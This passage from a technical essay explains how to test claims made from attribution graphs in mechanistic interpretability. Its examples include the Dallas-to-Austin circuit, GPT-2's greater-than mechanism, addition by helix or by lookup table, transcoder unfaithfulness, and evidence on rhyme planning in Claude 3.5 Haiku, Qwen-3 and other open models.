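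Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They often needed negative multiples to change an answer, and suspect that this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They may well be right. In their acronym example, only one feature was labelled "say _A", whereas another supernode contained six features. Suppressing the "say _A" feature had little effect at a strength of −1 but a visible effect at −5. But the same pattern could appear if a feature plays almost no part in the normal computation and its direction affects the output only when the intervention is strong enough.

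Large changes also take the model further from the conditions the graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph may therefore predict a change's effect on the next step well but its effect on the final answer badly.

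A negative result doesn't rule out the claimed mechanism. If the model still outputs "Austin" after the checker switches off the Texas features, other parts of the model may have compensated. Inactive features can become active, and Texas features that the author never pinned can stay active. Information about the state may also pass through the error terms, which the intervention leaves unchanged. The library returns all the new feature activations after an intervention, so the checker can at least look for features that compensated.

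The model may also have a second route to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. In their Gemma-2-2B graph, Lindsey and colleagues found "shortcut" paths straight from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. The 8.7% that "Austin" kept in the Dallas test could come from these shortcuts or be left over from the Texas route. Some of the features labelled "Texas" may also really respond to Dallas and feed both routes, in which case suppressing them would weaken the shortcuts too.

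To estimate how much each route contributes, the checker can suppress them separately and then together. A good measure is the "Austin" logit minus the average logit of the other state capitals, since this doesn't depend on what happens to words like "the". With invented numbers:

| Suppressed | "Austin" minus other capitals | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | – |
| Texas route | 4 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 3 |
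| Both | 0 | 6 |

Here the two separate losses add up to 5, but suppressing both routes together causes a loss of 6. Each route partly compensates for the other, so suppressing only one would underestimate its contribution. In practice, part of the shortcut may run through error nodes, or directly from the "Dallas" token through attention, and that part has no feature to suppress.

### Controls

The most important control is to suppress other features by the same amount. A checker can draw 99 random sets of features that are active on "Dallas", in the same layers as the Texas features, and scale each set so that Δ has the same length as it does for the Texas set. If the Texas set lowers "Austin" more than all 99 do, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

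Random features are a fairly weak comparison, because most features have little effect on any particular answer. A stronger comparison uses features that are active on "Dallas" and influential in the graph but that a blind reader did not label "Texas". If suppressing those produces another state's capital just as often, the "Texas" label doesn't help predict the effect of suppressing a feature.

Testing a range of strengths is nearly as useful. For the Texas features, the checker could try 2, 0, −1, −2 and −4 times the original value. Doubling the value should make "Austin" more likely, and each step down should make it less likely. If nothing changes until the answer suddenly switches at −4, the result may be an artefact of such a large intervention.

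The layer range should be handled the same way. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes any supernode look more important. With 5 strengths and 10 ranges, a checker has 50 chances to find a striking result, so each random set should be tested at the same 50 combinations. The full sweep can also help show where the next step in the mechanism is. For the "Analytics" features in their acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect to level off before layer 13, where the next features in the chain begin, and to shrink once the range covered those features. A different pattern would have suggested that the next step was somewhere else.

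Finally, the checker should write down the predictions before running anything, because it is easy to explain almost any output afterwards. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. One could explain the 8 by supposing that the model added the remaining 9 to itself, but then suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

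Good predictions also cover what should stay the same. In the 18-layer model's graph for the English version of the Michael Jordan prompt, the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" feature groups lie on separate paths to "basketball". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either group, the answer changed a lot and the other group changed comparatively little. For the Dallas prompt, a checker could predict that adding features for Ohio will make the model answer "Columbus" without changing the features on the word "capital".

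The published demonstrations used few of these controls. Hanna and colleagues report only one setting for each of the Dallas and Spanish tests. Neither they nor Lin reports a comparison with random features or mentions recording predictions in advance, although "Sacramento" follows so directly from the claim that it hardly needed recording. These omissions are understandable in short demonstrations of new software, but an independent checker could usefully add the missing controls.

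Ameisen and colleagues went further by varying the layers of the intervention and, for some supernodes, its strength. Birardi and Paulo added a test with shuffled labels, which never produced the intended capital. This test is the closest published equivalent to a random-feature control for this kind of prompt.

### What would count against the claim

Suppose the claim is that Gemma-2-2B uses a Texas step on this prompt. The checker has confirmed that the Texas features are active and has run the controls. The possible results then bear on the claim in different ways:

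| Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| "Austin" falls no more than with random sets at any strength, and no other features take over | Strong evidence against it |
| "Austin" survives, but previously inactive features become active | Undecided, because the model may have compensated |
| Non-Texas features on "Dallas" have the same effect as the Texas ones | Evidence against Texas as the intermediate step |
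| California features promote Californian cities, but "Sacramento" no more than the rest | Evidence against a separate "capital" step |
| "Austin" falls steadily as the strength increases, and other capitals replace it | Evidence for it |

The strong negative result in the top row needs support from more than one kind of patching. A patching range that covers the later steps prevents the Texas features from acting through them, so the checker would also need to get the same result with iterative patching or with a range that ends soon after the last Texas feature.

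A stronger claim is easier to refute. To refute the claim that the model mainly uses the Texas step, the checker only needs to show that "Austin" keeps most of its lead without the Texas features and loses most of it without the shortcut. That result would not refute the weaker claim that the model uses the Texas step at all, since the step could still contribute a small part of the answer.

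## Comparing the graph with other prompts, dictionaries and methods

Most of the tests so far use one prompt and one set of transcoders, so their results may depend on the wording of that prompt or on the transcoders' training. Interpretability researchers call a trained set of features a dictionary, and two dictionaries for the same model can divide the same computation into different parts. To find out how misleading this can be, researchers can graph a mechanism they have already worked out by other means.

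### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a model should continue with a number greater than 11. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien used interventions, but no transcoders, to study how the smallest version of GPT-2 does this. They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

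Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether an attribution graph would lead to the same mechanism. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text. The transcoder had 49,152 features in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. Its token accuracy was 59%, presumably the share of tokens on which the replacement model's top choice matched GPT-2's.

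The researchers made a single graph, for the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features with the strongest edges, which gave 160 features before they removed duplicates. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated each feature's direct effect on the logit of every possible end year:

effect on year t = a · (d · u(t))

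Here a is the feature's activation, d is the sum of its decoder vectors over all the layers it writes to, and u(t) is the vector that converts the model's final activations into a logit for t.

Much of the result agreed with the earlier study. The most influential features favoured larger numbers, and their effects had a broadly similar pattern to those of the neurons. The graph also led to these features without the laborious interventions of the original work. But several other features were harder to reconcile with a greater-than mechanism:

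| Feature | Where it is active in example texts | Direct effect on the end year |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Before the later years in texts full of dates | Promotes years above 12, and especially above 60, for almost any starting year |
| 461858 | Before the larger numbers in a sequence | Only for starting years 06 to 14: promotes years from about 10 to 30 and suppresses later ones |
| 349410 | Before numbers under 30 | Only for starting year 11: promotes years around 11 |
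| 402486 | Before numbers under 31 | Only for starting years under 27: promotes early years and suppresses late ones |
| 399423 | Between opposites, as in "pros and cons" | After odd starting years: promotes even years and suppresses odd ones |

The researchers chose these examples by hand for being clear or interesting, so the table doesn't show how common such features are.

Feature 425104 appears from its example texts to compare years, but it promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Goodfire says the reason is unclear and suggests that the calculation misses how features interact, or that a method designed for neurons doesn't work as well for features that write to several layers.

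The formula explains part of the puzzle. A feature has one activation at a time and its decoder vectors never change, so a different starting year can strengthen or weaken all its direct effects together but can't move the point where suppression turns into promotion. No single feature could promote exactly the later years for every starting year, but a group of features could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature always adds 2 to the logit of 62, and another subtracts 5 but is active only when the starting year's last two digits are above 80. Together they raise the logit by 2 when the starting year is 1711 and lower it by 3 when it is 1790. Feature 425104 can therefore promote 62 when the starting year is 1790 and still belong to a correct greater-than mechanism.

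The narrow features have a different explanation. A graph of the 1711 prompt contains only features that are active when the starting year is 11. Goodfire expects that other prompts would reveal many similar features for other ranges, and that combining scores over many prompts might remove some distractions. Lindsey and colleagues add that the narrowness probably results from how training encourages sparse transcoders to represent a computation. These explanations are reasonable, but neither group tested them by graphing other prompts.

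The parity feature, 399423, is the strangest because preferring even years doesn't help find a later one. The researchers interpret it as a general representation of opposition that also covers odd and even numbers. One pattern of output effects and some example texts are limited evidence for such a broad interpretation. They report no interventions on the feature, and suppressing it would prove little, for the same reason as in the Spanish test.

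A better test would bypass the transcoder and use the real MLP outputs of layers 8 to 11. It would start at layer 8 because Goodfire places feature 425104 there, and the parity feature is there too if the numbering runs continuously through the layers. A checker could measure how much these outputs favour even years over odd ones, and compare the results after odd and even starting years. If there is no difference, other features or error terms must cancel the parity feature's effect, and the feature is probably an artefact. If there is a difference, GPT-2's MLPs really do respond to whether the starting year is odd or even, as the feature suggests.

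### Getting from one prompt to a general mechanism

An attribution graph traces a single input, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that researchers often discover general algorithms by studying many related prompts together. They suggest that future tools could merge graphs automatically. Until then, a checker can use a single graph to decide what to measure on a larger set of texts.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Their graph for one prompt contained two features that seemed to track the number of characters already on the line, one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at 45 to 65. They then averaged every feature's activation at each character count across a large set of texts and found a family of ten such features with overlapping ranges.

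Unlike the graph alone, the family supports the claim that the model keeps a running count of characters. The researchers also tested the claim without relying on individual features. They averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

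The graph still helped identify the right quantities to study. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the task without a graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

A checker could apply a similar approach to the greater-than study by making graphs for starting years 05, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, collecting the influential features from all ten, and plotting each feature's activation against the starting year. If narrow features appear across the whole range, they may form a family like the one for character counts. If they cluster around a few years, GPT-2 may have learned special cases instead. In both cases, the checker should test the result on years not used to choose the features.

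### Does a model add with a helix or a lookup table?

Researchers disagree more seriously about how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100:

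helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list in brackets has nine terms, and the matrix C maps them into the model's activations.

Each circle works like a dial. To add 36 and 59 on the dial that repeats every 10, the model would turn it by six tenths of a turn and then by nine tenths, ending at 5, the last digit of 95. The dial that repeats every 100 would end at 95. In this "Clock" algorithm, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, MLP layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 seem to build the new helix, and layers 19 to 27 seem to read from it.

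The evidence that models use the helix is good. The researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations on that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. At the best layer in GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own activations for the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no meaningful effect, so the result isn't just due to a flexible formula.

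Attribution graphs of addition don't show a helix. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs show "lookup table features" for particular combinations of inputs. Such a feature might be active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They suggest that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations, because training encourages them to preserve information but not its arrangement in space. A transcoder could give the right output for every sum while losing the fact that 6 comes between 5 and 7 on a circle.

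The two accounts don't necessarily conflict over how a model represents numbers. In the line-breaking study, the averages for the 150 character counts lie on a curve, which the ten features reproduce closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the features as two descriptions of the same thing, and say that splitting a simple shape into many features imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it. Lookup features for addition might similarly mark out points on the circles.

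The accounts could conflict over how a model gets from two numbers to their sum, since turning a dial is different from retrieving a stored answer. The evidence for the Clock is also weakest at this step. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified layers that take in the helices for the two numbers and produce one for the sum, but couldn't isolate the calculation in between. They acknowledge that a model may combine the Clock with other methods. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

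The lookup account doesn't come only from work with transcoders. Nikankin and colleagues, whose work Kantamneni and Tegmark discuss, studied neurons and concluded that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a definite algorithm. But the most important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that responds most strongly when the sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but it could be part of a clock when combined with others.

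To help separate the two accounts, a checker could shift the first number by a tenth of a turn on the circle that repeats every 10, with matching shifts on the circles that repeat every 2 and 5. If the model uses a clock, the last digit of the answer should rise by 1 (or go from 9 to 0) for nearly every value of the second number, including in sums that the checker did not use to find the circles. If the shift works only for a few combinations of numbers, the lookup account is more plausible. Even if the shift works for nearly all of them, the lookup features could still correctly describe small parts of the clock.

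The choice of model matters when comparing a graph with the helix study. All three models in that study treat each number in these sums as one token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits and must need further steps to combine them. Gemma-2-2B, the model in the Dallas graph, probably does the same, so a Gemma graph with no helix is not a failed replication of their result. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that repeating patterns in number representations are universal among language models, but that a geometry in which a flat boundary can separate the groups of numbers appears only with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimisers.

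### When a transcoder takes a shortcut

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders do at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It also applies them to GPT-2's greater-than circuit. But good average scores don't guarantee that a transcoder reaches each output by the same steps as the model.

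*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests a cross-layer transcoder on a small network whose steps the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs and checks whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, like entries in a lookup table. The real network cannot compute the answer without the second layer's only neuron, so the transcoder's one-step account is wrong.

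Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty increases only slowly as a feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, that length is √4 = 2 times what it would be for one layer, whereas four separate features would have four times the penalty of one. A feature in a per-layer transcoder can't write to several layers, and in the small network that kind of transcoder recovered the second step.

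The researchers found signs of the same problem in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders and Hanna and Piotrowski's cross-layer transcoders. The mismatch in the Dallas paper came from the same two collections. Every layer contributed a similar amount to the top logit in the per-layer graphs, while nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers in the cross-layer graphs.

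The two collections suggested different mechanisms for Gemma's prediction of "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and looked like pure memorisation. When the researchers suppressed the verb features at a modest strength of −0.7, the model wrote "selling" instead, and a similar change occurred on a licence they had made up.

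This is fairly strong evidence that Gemma uses information about verb forms in both texts. It doesn't show how much of the real licence the model has memorised. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers concede that some of the intermediate steps could be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders.

A cross-layer transcoder may skip the Texas step, so a cross-layer graph without that step is only weak evidence against the Dallas claim. A Texas step that does appear in a cross-layer graph is more convincing than the same step in a per-layer graph, because it appeared despite the transcoder's bias toward skipping steps.

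Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a simple model that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. Normally the transcoder learned the right features. But when one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, but the original model processes that input the same way as any other.

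The two mechanisms give the same output on the repeated input, but their outputs differ if the input changes slightly. Suppose the special feature outputs its activation in each of the first three places, and its activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2. Lowering the first input from 1 to 0.9 lowers the activation to 0.9, so the feature's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1).

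When Olah added a training penalty for responding to small changes differently from the original model, the transcoder's special feature disappeared. He stresses that the work is very preliminary, and it is unclear how often this happens in real language models. Still, web text contains many copies of licences, standard notices and famous quotations, so graphs of such passages deserve extra suspicion. Rewording the passage slightly is an easy first test.

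### Using the model's own neurons

A checker can avoid these training artefacts by tracing neurons instead of transcoder features. Neurons are part of the model, so there is no dictionary to train and no error term for what a dictionary fails to reproduce. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual objection that a neuron circuit needs far too many parts.

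One study compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The parents are". To score a circuit, the researchers kept its neurons unchanged, set everything outside it to average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also averaged the circuit and kept the rest unchanged, to see whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made it about as compact as the sparse autoencoder circuits.

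The difference came from using the activations inside each MLP layer instead of the layer's output, and from estimating each neuron's contribution more accurately. Neurons are separate units inside the layer but are mixed together in its output, and the first change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The estimation method freezes attention patterns, as attribution graphs do, so it also can't explain how the model forms those patterns. However, the researchers scored the resulting circuits on the original model.

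The same study comes closest to independently replicating the Dallas result. For a Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons with high scores in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups in the original Claude 3.5 Haiku graph. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the state the top answer instead of the capital.

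So an account with separate steps for the state and its capital doesn't depend on transcoders. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups they were looking for and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand. Some of the groups' names also fit their neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. The interventions on the "Texas" group and the "say a capital" neuron are therefore better evidence than the match between the two diagrams.

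### Dictionary size and random seeds

Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this and found the character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to the width of the line. In a less clear case, models seem to predict a rhyme for "bent" using features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the full rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces.

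Two dictionaries of the same type and size can also differ because training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. None of the comparisons above changes only the seed, so they don't show how much of a graph would stay the same after retraining. Testing this directly takes a lot of computing but is possible. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 graphics cards, or 136 card-hours. Training with two seeds would take 272 card-hours, plus about 4 terabytes of storage for the compressed activations, which both runs could share. The checker would then match features by how similarly they respond to the same texts, not by index number.

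For Gemma-2-2B, an easier but less precise test is to compare its three sets of transcoders, one per-layer and two cross-layer of different sizes. If a group of Texas features appears in all three and has a similar effect on the answer, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dictionary. If it appears in only one or two, we can't tell whether the type, the size, the seed or something else is responsible, because the sets come from separate training runs and differ in several ways at once.

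### Telling a false claim from an artefact

More than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. Even small transformers trained on clock-style arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, don't all use the same method. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the "Pizza" algorithm, a rival to the Clock that explains some of these models better. Finding a second circuit that gives the right answers therefore doesn't show that the first is wrong.

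Olah distinguishes between a transcoder that uses a different mechanism from the model and one that describes the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way. The first problem makes claims based on the graph false, while the second only makes the graph harder to understand. To tell which problem a graph has, a checker needs a prediction on which the rival accounts of the mechanism differ.

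The rule is to reject a claim only when it fails a test on the original model, and the test doesn't depend on the disputed dictionary. If two dictionaries give conflicting results and no such test exists, the claim is undecided.

For the Dallas claim, a checker can adapt the method from the line-breaking study. The first step is to run the same prompt with many other Texan and Californian cities and average the model's activations on the city's name for each state. The checker then changes the activations on "Dallas" in the original model:

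new = old − average for Texan cities + average for Californian cities

Leaving Dallas out of the average makes it less likely that facts specific to Dallas produce the result. The checker should try the change at several layers, since the model takes some layers to compute the state, and repeat it with random groups of cities as a control.

If the Texas account is right, the answer should change from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and the same intervention on the prompt "The state containing Dallas is" should produce "California". The second prompt is needed because the averages might contain information about capitals instead of states. As a further control, the checker can copy all the activations on "Oakland" into the Dallas prompt. If that produces "Sacramento" but the averages never do, the model is probably relying on facts about individual cities.

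| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both answers change as predicted, but one dictionary has no Texas features | The claim stands, and the missing step is an artefact of that dictionary |
| Copying "Oakland" changes the answer, but the averages have no effect at any layer | The claim is probably false for this prompt, even if several dictionaries contain Texas features |
| The change works for Dallas but not for most other Texan cities | The claim may hold for Dallas but not as a general mechanism |
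| Only the capital changes, and the state does not | Undecided, because the averages may carry information about capitals |
| Neither the averages nor "Oakland" changes the answer | Undecided, because the test may be looking in the wrong layers or at the wrong token |

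## Checking a claim about a model whose weights are not public

Every test of the Dallas claim requires running Gemma-2-2B. The best-known claims from attribution graphs are about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders cannot download. In September 2026, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* still described both Haiku and its 30-million-feature transcoder as proprietary. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic can regenerate a Haiku graph or intervene on its features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say in *What's the plan?* that the Haiku findings "cannot be independently reproduced". Outsiders can still read the published graphs closely and test the same claims in open models.

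### What a reader can check in the Haiku graphs

Neuronpedia's public menus include the graphs from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, as Lin announced in June 2025. In one of the paper's examples, Haiku is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completes the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues claim that the model chooses candidates for the last word before it starts the second line.

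"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token between the two lines. Those features then promote "say rabbit" features just before the final word. A reader can confirm the positions, the edges and their signs in the graph. The paper also claims that the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, which is harder to confirm because pruning may have removed weaker activations at other positions.

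The viewer shows texts that activate each feature, so a second reader can relabel the features without seeing the original labels. Readers can't test the labels on new texts, because that requires the model and the transcoder. If a "rabbit" feature also responds to hares, a reader will find out only if the displayed examples mention hares.

Readers can also look for what the simplified diagram omits. Lindsey and colleagues say, for instance, that their diagram of how Haiku finds a French antonym leaves out a "predict size" group with a weaker effect. A blog review of their paper makes a similar point about the couplet, that the word "carrot" probably favours "rabbit" over "habit" independently of the rhyme. A reader can follow the edges from "carrot" and estimate its share of the influence on "rabbit". A large share would not refute the claim. "Carrot" could act through the features on the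 newline, which would help to explain why the model chose "rabbit", or mainly on the last position, which would make it a separate route to the answer.

| What the claim depends on | Can a reader check it from the graph? |
|---|---|
| Which features feed which, and where | Yes, for the nodes and edges that survived pruning |
| Whether the labels fit the displayed texts | Yes |
| Whether the labels fit other texts | No |
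| How much of the computation the graph covers | Only if the file has the unpruned edge weights |
| What happened in the interventions | No |
| How the authors chose their prompts | No |

Lindsey and colleagues say that they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. This is a good precaution, but readers cannot verify it. Jacopin points out that the paper also gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities for the rhyme experiments, and that its figures are interactive instead of numerical. Anthropic could publish these numbers without releasing any weights.

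Developers can upload graphs of closed models to Neuronpedia, so when a claim about a 2026 frontier model rests on an attribution graph, the first thing to look for is a link to the graph itself. If the developer publishes only a finished diagram, readers can't check what it leaves out.

### The evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes

A model could write a rhyming line by improvising, which would mean composing most of the line and only then looking for a word that both fits and rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this. When the graph suggested planning instead, they ran several interventions:

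- **Changing the position.** They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this on the newline.
- **Changing the word in other poems.** They added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.
- **Looking at the words in between.** A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" led to lines with a different structure, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

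In the position test, adding "green" provides better evidence than suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". If the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, suppressing them elsewhere would have no effect because there is nothing to suppress. Adding "green" could have had an effect at any position, including just before the final word, but it worked only on the newline.

The 70% figure has a wide margin of error. If each of the two features was tested on all 25 poems, 35 of 50 trials succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The paper's table of successes also includes a "rabbit" trial that produced the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare". The table may contain a mistake, or the researchers may have counted close synonyms. Either way, a reader can't recalculate the percentage without the full list of lines.

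A line that ends with the added word doesn't prove that the model wrote towards it. In some of the published lines, the earlier words clearly lead up to the ending, as in "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In others, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", the last word seems tacked on. The evidence that the newline controls the last word is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shapes the rest of the line.

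### Planning in Qwen-3, by model size

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar planning in five open Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
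- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and that might cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" in between whether or not it had already represented Austin.

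The simplest of their tasks requires planning one word ahead. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between. A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the failures. On a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

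In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by switching off such features where a model had succeeded and multiplying their activations by five where it had failed. On the "an" examples, switching them off hurt performance and boosting them greatly improved it, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help.

An "accountant" feature might raise the logit of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features again while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. The planning features must therefore work largely through other features, which is what a backward step from "accountant" to "an" would require. The researchers had less success with a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

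For the rhyme test, the researchers had Qwen-3 32B write 985 opening lines and let the five smaller models complete the couplets. They made graphs of up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, they found little sign of planning during most of the second line. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

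| Qwen-3 model | Choosing "an" | Completing couplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 1.7B | Never | Often fails to rhyme |
| 4B | Sometimes | No strong backward planning |
| 8B | More often | Steering can change the rhyme, but no strong backward planning |
| 14B | Over 80% correct | Rhymes about 60% of the time; steering can change the rhyme, but no strong backward planning |

To change the rhyme, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model complete both. If the model had written towards the new rhyme, the line written under steering should have led to that rhyme more often, but the model produced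 it about equally often after either line.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few couplet graphs from the 14B model had a "say night" feature active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers added such features to models continuing children's stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the planned word, such as "had a recurring dream". But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

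Jacopin describes this study as reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen-3, but it reproduced only forward planning. The condition for forward planning is easy to meet in a rhyming task, because even a model that improvises has to get the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, so changing the sound there will change the rhyme. The claim about Haiku is more specific. Its most interesting part is that the model composes the line to reach a chosen word, and the Qwen-3 study found little support for that.

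The study is not independent of the original. Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped write both of the 2025 papers on attribution graphs, and Hanna did the work as an Anthropic Fellow. Their result on couplets was mostly negative, which makes it unlikely that they were too eager to confirm the earlier claim. Another group using other methods could still catch mistakes caused by the transcoders or by how the researchers identified rhyme features.

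### Tests by other groups

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. Their method is close to the test with Texan and Californian cities proposed for the Dallas claim, but it uses rhymes instead of states and multiplies the difference between the averages by 1.5. Adding this difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

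They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. As evidence for backward planning, they took a second line that a model had written, hid the first line, and had the model supply the last word again. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. But a model could pass this test even if it chose its rhyme only a few words before the end, because even a short phrase can make one ending likely. The result is compatible with the short-range planning in Qwen-3 and doesn't show that models plan before they start the line.

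This group also has some connection to Anthropic's work, since Callum McDougall co-wrote both this paper and the Haiku paper. The two later studies have no visible ties to the Haiku paper's authors.

In one of them, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching. They took pairs of opening lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. They then counted how often the completed couplet used the copied rhyme. Each rate below comes from 100 completions, with all layers patched at once:

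| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the newline. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the last word stopped changing the rhyme and patching the newline started to change it, so the model seems to move the rhyme information from one to the other. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Copying only the rhyme information these heads carried changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, while replacing all the activations on the newline at the best single layer changed it in 63%. Each rate comes from only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is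 far too large to be noise.

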